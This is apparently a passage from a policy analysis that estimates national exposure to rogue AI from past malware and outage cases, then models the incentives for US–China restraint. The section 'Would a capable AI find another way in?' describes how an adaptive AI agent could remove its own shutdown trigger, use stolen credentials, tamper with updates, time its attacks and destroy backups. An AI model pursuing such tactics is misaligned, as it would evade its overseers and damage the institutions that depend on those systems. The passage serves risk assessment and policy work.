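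The year 2000 bug is a poor test of dependence, because low dependence, cheap repairs and a small underlying problem would each have led to few failures. It is more useful as a warning about the ratings, because the Senate committee admitted afterwards that little was known about how automated other countries' power and telecoms were. The ratings for China and Russia are limited by the same lack of knowledge today.

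### WannaCry

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers and demanding payment. It was a worm, meaning it copied itself between computers without anyone's help. It spread to up to 10,000 computers an hour, according to Columbia SIPA (2022). Two months before the attack, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that WannaCry used, at least in newer versions of Windows.

If dependence alone determined damage, the United States would have suffered more than Russia or China. The infection counts suggest the opposite, although the counts for Russia are inconsistent.

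| Count | What it measures | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | Infected machines | 25,829 | 22,991 | 4,557 |
| Kryptos Logic | Attempts to infect or reinfect machines over two weeks | Just over 1 million | 6.26 million | 1.17 million |

The first row comes from Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most* and the second from SecurityWeek. Bitsight's count better reflects how many computers the worm infected, because a single machine could account for many attempts in the other count. Two antivirus companies, Kaspersky and Avast, also put Russia first. Kaspersky is Russian and has many customers there, so its count may exaggerate Russia's share.

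Missing updates probably explain much of the difference. About 70 per cent of computer users in China and 64 per cent in Russia had unlicensed software, according to Engadget's *Pirated Windows led to WannaCry's spread in China and Russia* (2017), compared with about a fifth in the United States. Unlicensed copies of Windows often didn't receive security fixes. A computer's age mattered less than whether it had the update, although CNN (2017) also blamed Russia's ageing computers. The worm hit Windows 7 hardest, and Microsoft still supported that version.

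WannaCry's reach also varied within countries. Most Chinese internet providers had blocked the network port that the worm used, but many universities, police offices and petrol stations had left it open, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017).

The United States was also lucky with the timing. Each copy of the worm tried to contact a particular web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. A British researcher registered that address while it was still morning in America, which stopped many copies from spreading.

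The number of infections was a poor guide to the harm. Avast found that 60 per cent of infected computers were in Russia, but Britain's health system suffered the worst known disruption, according to Fortune (2017). Hospitals there cancelled thousands of appointments. Many infections elsewhere were probably on home computers, where being locked out does less harm than in a hospital, which may have to turn patients away if it can't open their records.

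### NotPetya

NotPetya followed in June 2017. Hackers hid it in an update to tax software that was nearly standard among Ukrainian companies. It also demanded a ransom, but it mainly made data permanently unreadable. Several governments, including the American and British ones, blamed Russia.

NotPetya's spread at first depended mostly on who did business in Ukraine, whereas a ranking by digital dependence would again have pointed to the richest countries. It infected about 12,500 machines in Ukraine before reaching 64 other countries, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. It spread only through internal networks, probably because its makers wanted to confine the damage to their target, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. But multinational companies' networks crossed borders, so an office in Ukraine could infect headquarters in Copenhagen. Patching helped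 less than it had against WannaCry, because NotPetya could also steal passwords from one computer and use them to enter others that had the update.

Russian companies suffered too. CFR's *NotPetya* lists the oil company Rosneft among the victims. The steelmaker Evraz said the attack had hit its information systems but not its output, according to Fortune (2017). Evraz's offices clearly depended on those computers, but its steelmaking could continue without them for a while.

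The White House put total damage at more than $10 billion, according to EuRepoC (2023). A list published by Zinio gives the losses at six large companies:

| Company | Home country | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT | United States | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | France | $384 million |
| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million |
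| Mondelēz | United States | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Britain | $129 million |

The biggest known dollar losses fell on companies from rich countries, which seems to fit the glass house argument, but Ukraine suffered far more relative to the size of its economy. By one estimate, it lost more than $400 million, or about 0.4 per cent of its annual output. The United States would have lost only about 0.05 per cent of its output even if American companies had borne the entire $10 billion.

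Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended partly on a chance power cut in Ghana. The company needed an intact copy of the records that controlled access to its network, and its modern offices had none. It found one in its Ghana office, which the power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and kept restarting. The update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*), but many of those devices belonged to organisations that other people couldn't easily do without. Emergency phone lines failed, hospitals postponed procedures, and airlines cancelled or delayed thousands of flights.

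By the time of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, China was heavily dependent on computers, so dependence alone would have predicted serious trouble there. Windows had about 87 per cent of personal computer shipments in mainland China, compared with 79 per cent in the rest of the world, according to NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024). Yet the outage barely affected daily life in China, because Chinese companies hardly used CrowdStrike's product. It mainly affected foreign businesses there, including international hotel chains.

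Russia's digital ministry also reported no sign of trouble at airlines and banks, according to Global Times (2024). Both the ministry and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, used the outage to promote home-grown software. Their claims about who escaped the outage are still believable, since independent analysts gave much the same account of China.

The update reached Australia during its working day, while it was night in the United States and fewer computers there were on. *China got through the CrowdStrike meltdown virtually unscathed. Here's why*, an Australian report republished by kucera.news, puts the possible cost to Australian businesses at more than $1 billion. But the time of day can't explain all of the difference between countries, because it was also daytime in Indonesia and China. Only a few thousand computers in Indonesia used the product, and most Indonesian airlines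 and airports didn't use it.

CrowdStrike's software is expensive, so its customers in Asia and the Pacific were mostly in richer places such as Australia, Singapore and New Zealand. Wealth therefore widened the outage's reach, whereas the missing updates that helped WannaCry spread were more common in poorer countries. Ranking countries by digital dependence would have been roughly right about Australia and Indonesia but badly wrong about China.

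Recovery times also varied between companies in the same country. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but affected companies often had to repair their crashed computers one at a time. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other American airlines returned to normal much sooner.

### Amazon's cloud outage

On 20 October 2025 a faulty update to a database service in northern Virginia set off a chain of failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has about 30 per cent of the world's cloud computing market, according to Michigan Public (2025). The disruption lasted 15 hours and led to 11 million reports on Downdetector, an outage-tracking website, according to CBS News' *Here's what experts say the Amazon Web Services outage reveals*.

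Britain and Australia each had about 15 outage reports per 1,000 people, compared with about 9 in the United States. A ranking based on either dependence or the location of the fault would have put the United States near the top. About 3 million reports came from the United States, 1 million from Britain and 418,000 from Australia, according to Liputan6's *AWS Outage*. The trouble began just after three in the morning on the American east coast, when people in Britain were starting work and Australians were at home for the evening.

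These figures count complaints rather than losses, and people in some countries may be more likely to use Downdetector. But they do show that being overseas gave little protection to organisations that rented the same servers. The outage affected British government services, including the Gov.uk website, according to AfroTech.

Engineers had fixed the original fault by 6.35 a.m. Eastern time, but users reported new disruptions around noon. An estimate of recovery time based on how long it took to find and fix the first fault would have been much too short.

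### Reach against dependence

Shared software, patching and timing largely determined which organisations the worms and outages hit. The damage to each organisation depended more on how heavily it relied on computers and what fallbacks it had. The evidence about damage is thinner. It comes mostly from individual organisations, such as Britain's hospitals and Evraz, because almost nobody publishes losses by country. Famous failures may also be unusual, since people remember the ones that spread furthest.

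The cases support multiplying reach by dependence but expose weaknesses in how the method rates reach. The lowest rating is 0.2, which is far too high for a Chinese company that didn't have CrowdStrike's product. The highest rating is only four times the lowest, whereas Bitsight counted nearly six times as many WannaCry infections in Russia as in the United States. When the failure involves a known product, counting the essential organisations that use it would give a better estimate of reach.

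Where the evidence allows, each function should also have its own R inside the sum, because a country's hospitals may run unpatched computers while its banks are well protected.

### Would a capable AI find another way in?

A serious objection to using these cases is that the worms followed fixed rules and the faulty updates had no aims. NotPetya's makers had a target but couldn't confine the worm to it. The worm also couldn't devise a new plan when a route was closed. WannaCry stopped when it could contact a particular web address. A capable AI agent might notice such a weakness in its own code and remove it. If a port were blocked, it could try stolen passwords, a supplier's account or a different flaw.

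The objection is strongest against the idea that unusual software keeps a country safe. CrowdStrike's mistake could only harm computers that ran its product, but an agent could look for a way to tamper with the updates of the products that Chinese companies use instead. The fact that China escaped the 2024 outage is therefore weak evidence that its home-grown software would keep out such an agent.

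Patching should still help while agents look for easy targets, as Anthropic's models did in the summer's incidents. But it would help less if agents became good at finding flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Good timing offers even less protection, because an agent that runs for days can wait until a company's staff have gone home.

The lessons about harm apply better to rogue AI, because a hospital locked out of its records faces the same problems whatever the cause. Fallbacks are still valuable too, although an AI agent might look for backups and damage them first. An agent that adapts could also return while engineers are rebuilding the network, so recovery would probably take longer than it did in past outages.

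The objection is much weaker when the failure is in AI that a country has chosen to install. If a company sends a faulty model to thousands of banks, the model doesn't need to find a way in, so the CrowdStrike outage is quite a close comparison. The AI company's customers would be in trouble, while countries that used other models might hardly be affected.

For spreading agents, better AI could also make the glass house argument more accurate than it was in these cases. Suppose a highly automated country would lose four days of normal activity if agents got in, and a less automated one would lose two. If R is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, their exposures are 0.8 and 1.6 days. If agents become so capable that R is 0.8 in both, the exposures are 3.2 and 1.6 days, and the automated country is worse off. This assumes the automated country's defensive AI doesn't improve enough to keep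 R low, an assumption nobody can yet test.

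## Comparing the United States, China, Russia and others

The table below lists the ratings for the United States, China and Russia. All are illustrative judgements, and a range means the evidence didn't support a single value.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spreading agents** | | | |
| Reach (R) | 0.5 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery time (T) | 7 days | 7 days | 7–14 days |
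| Finance (w = 0.3) | D 0.8, F 0.5 | D 0.8, F 0.2 | D 0.8, F 0.5 |
| Infrastructure (w = 0.6) | D 0.8, F 0.5 | D 0.8, F 0.5 | D 0.5, F 0.5 |
| Armed forces (w = 0.1) | D 0.8, F 0.5 | D 0.5–0.8, F 0.5 | D 0.5, F 0.5–0.8 |
| **Failure of a country's own AI** | | | |
| Reach (R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery time (T) | 3 days | 3 days | 3–7 days |
| Finance (w = 0.3) | D 0.2–0.5, F 0.5 | D 0.2–0.5, F 0.5 | D 0.2–0.5, F 0.5 |
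| Infrastructure (w = 0.6) | D 0.2, F 0.8 | D 0.2–0.5, F 0.8 | D 0.2, F 0.8 |
| Armed forces (w = 0.1) | D 0.2–0.5, F 0.8 | D 0.2–0.5, F 0.8 | D 0.2, F 0.8 |

The weights are new. Infrastructure gets 0.6 because banks and armies soon struggle without electricity and phones. The low weight for armed forces suits a country at peace better than it suits Russia. The ratings omit nuclear command because days of lost service are a poor measure for it. They also omit hospitals, food supply and government offices, so even perfect ratings would cover only part of what a country could lose.

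China makes the best worked example because its three sectors differ. If agents get in and its armed forces have the lower D, the losses are:

| Sector | w × D × (1 − F) × T | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 7 | 1.34 |
| Infrastructure | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 7 | 1.68 |
| Armed forces | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 3.20 |

Multiplying the loss of 3.2 days by a reach of 0.2 gives an exposure of 0.64 days. With the higher ratings for reach and for the armed forces' dependence, the loss rises to 3.3 days and the exposure to 1.65 days.

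The same steps give the other results.

| Event | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents spreading through shared Western software | 1.4 days | 0.64–1.65 days | 0.98–2.07 days |
| Failure of a country's own AI | 2–4 hours | 2–5 hours | 2–9 hours |
| Complete takeover, first year | 365 days | 365 days | 365 days |

Each figure assumes that the event has happened somewhere, so the rows don't show which event deserves the most worry. An AI failure that happens every year could do more damage over a decade than one outbreak of spreading agents. For the United States, though, the failure would have to happen about nine times as often as the outbreak to do as much damage, even with the higher AI ratings.

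### Agents spreading through shared Western software

The ratings don't support ranking the United States first, even though most widely shared Western software is American and Americans depend on it heavily. China's exposure is higher than America's if the agents reach both countries equally easily, because so many Chinese shoppers have no good substitute for two payment apps. Russia's is also higher than America's if repairs take two weeks. The American figure has no range only because each of its ratings is a single value, and those values are no more certain than the others.

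The order depends a good deal on which product the agents exploit. If it resembles CrowdStrike's security software, which few Chinese organisations use, China's R is close to zero and the United States is clearly more exposed. But Windows runs on most Chinese personal computers. If a Windows flaw gave all three countries an R of 0.8, China would lose about 2.6 days, the United States about 2.2, and Russia between 1.6 and 3.3.

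Shared software is also becoming less Western. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) cites a Chinese report that found Chinese models held the top six places on a global ranking of AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes growing Chinese momentum across Africa after the success of DeepSeek. If an agent exploited a flaw in those models, many of its victims would be outside the West. Organisations that run downloaded copies wouldn't automatically receive a faulty update, but their copies could all have the same hidden flaw.

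### Failure of a country's own AI

The ranges for China and the United States have the same low end, but China's high end is about an hour worse, entirely because Chinese infrastructure may already depend on AI to a medium degree. Russia's range is the widest because its repairs could take a week.

Estimates of AI use in China conflict, which makes it hard to compare with the United States. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Its estimate for China was 16.4 per cent, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). China's internet information centre counted more than 700 million users by the end of June, or over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*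 (2026).

Americans use AI about twice as much as Chinese people by Microsoft's numbers, but considerably less than Chinese people if the Chinese count is right. The Chinese count is probably more accurate, because Microsoft works mainly from Windows computers and its own products and, as The Star notes, lacks consolidated data for China. Some of the gap between the two counts may also reflect growth, since the number of users in China rose by about 100 million in six months, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*.

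Neither figure shows what would stop if the AI failed. In the Chinese survey, 76 per cent of users asked AI to answer questions, and most of them could presumably manage for a few days without it. Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* reports, citing China Daily, that over 30 per cent of large Chinese manufacturers use AI. That figure is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many production lines depend on AI.

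China could become clearly more exposed than the United States if its automation plans succeed. Suppose that by 2030 China's dependence on AI is high in all three sectors while America's is medium, and that both countries have retired enough old software to leave only medium fallbacks. If repairs still take three days, China's exposure would be about 14 hours and America's about nine. Both figures would be well above today's, mostly because of the weaker fallbacks.

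### A takeover that overrides fallbacks

In a complete takeover, R and D are 1 and F is 0 for every country, and no country recovers. Every country loses the whole year, so the differences between them disappear.

The differences between countries don't quite disappear in a less complete takeover. If an AI disabled computers everywhere and defeated every attempt to replace them, but left people and simple machinery alone, reach, fallback and recovery time would be the same in the United States, China and Russia, and only D would differ. The United States would lose 80 per cent of its essential activity, China 77 to 80 per cent and Russia 59 per cent. The glass house argument predicts this order, but losing 59 per cent of essential activity for a year would still be a catastrophe. The estimate becomes less reliable with time, because people would eventually invent new ways to work without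 computers.

### Changing the inputs

These tests all use spreading agents, since that event gives the largest differences between the three countries. Each row changes only one thing. A dash means the country's figure doesn't change.

| Change | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 days | 0.64–1.65 | 0.98–2.07 |
| Equal weights for the three sectors | – | 0.60–1.68 | 0.88–2.10 |
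| American reach lowered to 0.2 | 0.56 | – | – |
| American reach raised to 0.8 | 2.24 | – | – |
| American infrastructure fallback lowered to 0.2 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Chinese finance fallback raised to 0.5 | – | 0.54–1.40 | – |
| Russian infrastructure dependence raised to 0.8 | – | – | 1.30–2.70 |

Weighting the sectors equally leaves the American figure unchanged, because all three American sectors have the same ratings, and changes the other countries' figures by at most a tenth of a day. Reach (R) matters much more, since changing America's rating by one step is enough to move its figure below both rivals' lowest figures or above both their highest.

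The comparison depends just as much on whether losses are measured in days of activity or in money. A rough conversion from days to money assumes that annual output is $30 trillion in the United States, $20 trillion in China and $2.5 trillion in Russia, and that each lost day of essential activity means a lost day of output.

| Measure | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days lost | 1.4 | 0.64–1.65 | 0.98–2.07 |
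| Total output lost | $115 billion | $35–90 billion | $7–14 billion |
| Output lost per person | $340 | $25–65 | $45–100 |
| Days lost × population | 480 million | 900 million–2.3 billion | 140–300 million |

The United States has the most to lose in dollars, mainly because Americans are rich. A day without electricity costs more in California than in Siberia, even if both places depend on it equally. China comes first if each person's lost day counts equally, because it has four times as many people as the United States. An insurer would care most about total dollars, while an aid agency might prefer to count people.

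Three conclusions hold under all of these changes. The United States loses the most dollars per person. Spreading agents cost each country more than a single failure of its own AI does today, and this also holds if any one of the ratings for AI failure changes by one step. American exposure in days is never more than about three and a half times China's lowest figure, a much smaller gap than the glass house argument implies between the United States and North Korea.

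America's lead in total dollars is less secure, because with a reach of 0.2 the United States would lose about $46 billion, which is within China's range. The three countries' ranking in days doesn't hold at all. Neither does their ranking for failures of their own AI, where equal weights cut China's small lead over the United States from about 80 minutes to 45.

### Four countries that test the argument

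Lithuania is a small, highly digital state. If its banks and armed forces resemble America's, its exposure to spreading agents is 1.4 to 2 days, with the difference due to slower repairs. Being small helps in some ways, because the government has fewer networks to check. Nearby Estonia also keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which is affordable for a country of 1.4 million people.

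Lithuania does worse when its own AI fails. Its exposure ranges from two hours to about a day. The upper figure is based on a 19-day wait for a foreign model, like the wait for Anthropic's Fable. A small digital state may therefore be more exposed than the United States even if both have the same D, because another country controls part of its recovery.

India is a large developing country that moved quickly to digital payments. Its instant payment system, UPI, started in 2016 and now handles more than 20 billion payments a month, about four fifths of them through two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay. UPI went down several times in March and April 2025, leaving people unable to pay for hours. The weakness resembles China's but is smaller, because far more Indians still use cash, which pays for perhaps half of consumer spending. D for Indian payments is therefore about 0.5 and F between 0.5 and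 0.8. In a week's failure, India would lose 0.7 to 1.8 days of normal payments, compared with 4.5 for China.

India's lower dependence may not last, because each shop that stops keeping change makes cash a little less useful. Indians also seem keen on AI. More than 80 per cent of Indian employees say they use it at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58 per cent worldwide, according to the Stanford survey that Khan (2026) describes in *UAE among top nations for AI adoption and talent amid investment boost*. But hundreds of millions of Indians work on farms and in small shops, and a survey of employees is little guide to how they would cope.

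Ranked by AI use alone, the United Arab Emirates would come first. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3 per cent of its working-age people used generative AI, nearly four times the global rate, according to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. *What happens when AI adoption becomes structural?*, an opinion column in Gulf News, gives a better idea of what the AI does. Abu Dhabi has given Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 26,000 civil servants, and its departments are working towards more than 1,000 agents. More than 40 government bodies are also moving their data centres to one shared cloud.

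Losing Copilot for a week would slow a lot of paperwork. A fault in the shared cloud would be worse, since it could stop many departments at once, including some that use little AI. The column argues that Emirati institutions built in security and continuity from the start, but it includes no test of how long they take to recover.

Water may matter more to the Emirates' exposure than any of the factors above. Most of the country's drinking water comes from desalination plants, which need electricity and control computers. Abu Dhabi has an underground reserve at Liwa that could supply about a million people for 90 days, and this reserve probably reduces the country's exposure more than any change to its AI policy would.

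North Korea fits the glass house argument best. Suppose R and D are each 0.2, F is 0.8 and repairs take a month. The loss is then 1.2 days if agents get in, and the exposure is about six hours, less than a fifth of America's. These ratings are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for North Korea's exposure to exceed America's.

There is little direct evidence. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describes American cyber operations against North Korea's missile tests that failed to halt its weapons development. This is consistent with North Korea having little for hackers to break, but a weapons programme can survive sabotage for many other reasons.

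North Korea's low exposure also reflects poor living conditions. The formula measures losses against a country's normal life, which in North Korea already includes long power cuts. A household without reliable electricity has less to lose when the grid's computers fail. The government could still suffer indirectly, because it steals cryptocurrency through other countries' networks and depends on trade with China. An event that stopped Chinese ports would hurt North Korea even if no agent entered the country.

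### Are poorer countries really safer?

Most poor countries are more connected than North Korea and have worse repair services than the United States. In the mostly poorer countries that Microsoft groups together as the Global South, about 66 per cent of people have internet access and 48 per cent have basic digital skills, compared with 90 and 70 per cent in the richer Global North. Countries with fewer connections have less that can break, but those short of digital skills also have fewer people who can fix it.

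Suppose a poor country has a D of 0.2, a medium fallback, and a reach of 0.8 because it can't afford to keep its software up to date. If its repairs take a week, its exposure is 0.56 days, well below America's 1.4. Its exposure matches America's if its repairs take about two and a half weeks. If they take a month, its exposure is 2.4 days, which is higher than America's even though the country is only a quarter as dependent.

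Repairs do sometimes take that long. In November 2022 an attack took down the government networks of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, and officials worked with paper and private email accounts for about a month. Working on paper helped a lot. If it replaced four fifths of the stopped work (an F of 0.8), repairs could take six weeks before the country was as exposed as the United States. But the attack affected government offices, and paper can't replace a mobile network or a power station.

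Some poor countries also depend heavily on one digital service. Most Kenyan adults use M-Pesa, a phone payment service run by a single company. Losing it would affect wages, school fees and market stalls across the country, even though Kenya's D might look low as a national average. A few days without income would hurt people with no savings much more than it would hurt most Americans, but this harm would barely show up in dollar estimates.

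A poor country can still recover well. According to an essay republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), Russia has had limited success against Ukraine's power, banking and communications networks, largely because Ukraine spent a decade building its defences. The attack on the mobile operator Kyivstar shows that those defences have gaps. Still, Ukraine probably has more practice at restoring damaged services than the much richer United States.

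Poorer countries with few digital systems are often safer, but only while they can still do those systems' work by hand or repair them reasonably fast.

### Mistakes to look for in other rankings

Anyone reading another ranking of countries' exposure to rogue AI should check for these mistakes:

- Using a measure of power. The United States came first overall in Harvard's 2022 index and North Korea came first in its financial category, according to SecureWorld. But a country can be good at stealing money while having few banks of its own to protect.

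- Treating AI use as dependence. An Emirati minister said that use of AI tools across government entities had reached 97 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks third globally in AI adoption as usage surges to 56%* (2026), which doesn't show how many services would close without them.

- Relying on one set of adoption figures. Microsoft puts the Emirates first in the world for AI use. A study that counted app downloads put it third, and the Stanford figures that Khan reports put it behind Singapore.

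- Ignoring gaps in the data. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Those are some of the countries that people most want to compare with the United States.

- Confusing making AI with needing it. The United States leads the world in AI innovation but came only 21st for AI use, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

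- Averaging different events, such as spreading agents and failures of a country's own AI.

- Switching between totals and shares. China can look safer than the United States in dollars and worse off in the number of people affected, so an author who changes units halfway through can support almost any order.

- Reading silence as safety, especially for Russia and China, which publish little about break-ins.

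- Leaving out recovery time.

- Giving each country a single score with no range. A reader can move one doubtful rating by a step and see whether the order changes, as it does for the United States, China and Russia.

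## Judging what unequal exposure does to the case for cooperation

If a rogue AI would harm one great power far more than its rival, the more exposed country has a strong reason to want both to be careful. The rival might refuse or ask for something in return. Most writers on AI rivalry skip this problem because they assume everyone would lose about the same.

### A test for mutual restraint

A state gains from mutual restraint when

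p × L > A

Here p is how much joint restraint lowers the probability of a loss of control, L is what the state would lose if it happened, and A is the advantage the state gives up by holding back. The table applies the test to two invented countries, X and Y, with amounts in billions of dollars. Joint restraint lowers the probability from 15 to 5 per cent, so p is 0.1.

| Case | L for X | L for Y | A for each | Net gain for X | Net gain for Y |
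|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 55 | 55 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ten to one | 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 | −3 |
| Ten to one, costlier restraint | 100 | 10 | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| Both lose everything | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4 | 1,996 | 1,996 |

With equal losses, each country gains $5.5 billion from the lower risk and pays $4 billion for it, so both should agree. When X's losses are ten times Y's, Y gains only $1 billion from the lower risk and ends up $3 billion worse off. Y will refuse if X offers only its own restraint. But X ends up $6 billion better off, so it could pay Y $4 billion and both would gain. The two countries' combined loss is $110 billion in both cases, and the inequality only means that X must offer more than its own restraint.

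If holding back costs each country $6 billion, no payment can make the deal worthwhile for both, because Y needs $5 billion and X can spare only $4 billion. Inequality isn't the cause, since two countries that would each lose $55 billion would turn down the same deal. Inequality prevents a worthwhile deal only when the more exposed country can't pay the other, or when the other doesn't trust that it will be paid.

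Both problems could arise between the United States and China. The more exposed side might offer computer chips, lower tariffs or access to its best defensive AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China might also doubt a promise of access to American AI after the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models.

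A ten-to-one split is an extreme case for these two countries. The widest gap in the estimates of their exposure in days is about 3.5 to one, and if the same $110 billion were split in that ratio, Y would be only $1.6 billion short.

Differences in exposure hardly matter if both countries would lose everything. A loss of $20 trillion is about a year's output for a very large economy. If restraint lowered the probability of that loss by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $20 billion to each country.

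### What kind of restraint is worth it

Mutual restraint can mean anything from reporting accidents to halting work on more powerful models, so A can be very small or very large. The rough estimates of the loss from an outbreak of spreading agents are about $115 billion for the United States and $35–90 billion for China. Cutting the probability of such an outbreak by ten percentage points would therefore be worth about $11.5 billion to the United States and $3.5–9 billion to China. By comparison, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, reports that American investment in developing advanced AI is already hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

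A long halt would presumably cost either country far more than $11.5 billion, so the risk from spreading agents alone can't justify one. A shared warning line costs almost nothing and would benefit both countries, however unequal their exposure. Unequal exposure matters most for measures between these extremes, such as delaying a model's release for a few months.

A also depends on who is ahead. Mutual restraint slows a country's own progress but also protects it from its rival's, so the country that is behind may gain from a slower race even if it has little to fear from rogue AI. Suppose the slowdown costs the leader $8 billion and gains the other country $2 billion. If the leader is the country that would lose $100 billion to rogue AI, it comes out $2 billion ahead and its rival $3 billion ahead, so they can agree without any payment. If the leader is the country that would lose only $10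 billion, it ends up $7 billion worse off and will want compensation.

The United States is widely thought to lead in AI, and it probably has more to lose in dollars. If both are true, unequal exposure makes a bargain easier, because the country that gives up the most also gets the most safety.

### Does everyone share the loss?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state losing control of its AI "jeopardizes the security of all states", but they don't compare how much different countries would lose. The claim is reasonable for a takeover, when no country's fallbacks would help. It is much weaker for an outbreak of spreading agents, because that might do little harm in some countries, such as North Korea. But restraint matters most from the United States and China, which control most of the computing power and seem to be exposed to a fairly similar degree.

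Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system of deterrence that doesn't rely on goodwill between states. Under this system, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The methods range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.

A threat of sabotage could replace a payment. In the ten-to-one example, Y stands to gain $4 billion by racing. If Y thinks X has an 80 per cent chance of wrecking its project, racing is worth only $0.8 billion to it, less than the $1 billion it gains from the lower risk. But Y might retaliate, and a heavily digital country has more to fear from retaliation, as American officials seem to have thought when they considered a cyberattack on Iran in 2012. Such a country may therefore be the least believable when it threatens sabotage, even though it has the most reason to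 do so.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states share an interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. They start from the usual case for racing, which assumes that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower any other state's armed forces. If so, a state that lost control of the system would face something stronger than its own army. People who want to race to superintelligence for its power should therefore take the danger of losing control of it just as seriously.

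They call the situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with scores. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither wants to race unless it expects the other to, so the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust rather than a conflict of interest.

Katzke and Futerman give both states the same scores, but changing one state's score shows how unequal exposure could matter. With the original scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If the rival is less exposed and values joint restraint at only 4, it should hold back only if it sees more than a one in three chance that the first state will. If it values joint restraint at 2 or less, it should race regardless of what it expects the first state to do. As a state's exposure falls, it can therefore become harder to reassure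 before cooperation becomes impossible.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of their argument, adds that inspections needn't be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the more doubt each side can tolerate about the other's compliance. By the same reasoning, the less exposed state would want stricter inspections, because a race would harm it less.

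Katzke and Futerman also show how states could rationally race despite a shared danger to human survival, if each fears that the other will carry on. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds the system.

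### The temptation to race alone

The simple test compares joint restraint with a race between both states, and leaves out the temptation to agree to a pause and then secretly carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this temptation in a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control. C is the harm from that loss of control relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a C of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

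The thresholds for pausing follow from their equations. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Each state will keep to a joint pause if C is at least about 1.6. It will pause even while its rival races only if C is at least about 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.

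Roussel and colleagues treat the cost C as the same for both states, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. But each state's threshold depends only on its own cost, so the equations also work with unequal costs. If C is 10 for one state and 1 for the other, the first always pauses and the second always races. By pausing, the exposed state gives up its chance of winning, but the probability of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because its rival will probably win.

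If the losses are 20 and 2, the ratio is still ten to one, but both states pause. The less exposed state now stands to lose enough that it keeps its promise, and it knows that the other will pause anyway. In this model, cooperation depends more on how much the less exposed state would lose than on the gap between the two.

The state that is behind needs a stronger reason to pause, because it would benefit most from catching up while the leader pauses. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both choose the same policy, it keeps to a joint pause once C reaches about 0.4, but its rival does so only once C reaches about 2.8. The weaker state can therefore benefit from mutual restraint, as in the simple test, and still be tempted to cheat.

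These thresholds are less exact than they look, because they depend on invented settings and assume that states make one choice and never revise it. The paper is a preprint, and one of its writers is Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the basic result doesn't depend on his organisation's opinion, and anyone who would assume a risk lower than 15 per cent can put their own figure into the equations.

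### Can a careful latecomer overtake the leader?

A country can also reduce its own losses without any agreement. Jackson argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later but manages the damage better could eventually benefit more than the one that developed it first. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon, during which accidents, misuse and social disruption reduce the benefits. He describes four possible futures, all with large benefits but different harms.

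| Scenario | AI incidents | Worldwide result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occasional and mostly small and local | Large net benefit |
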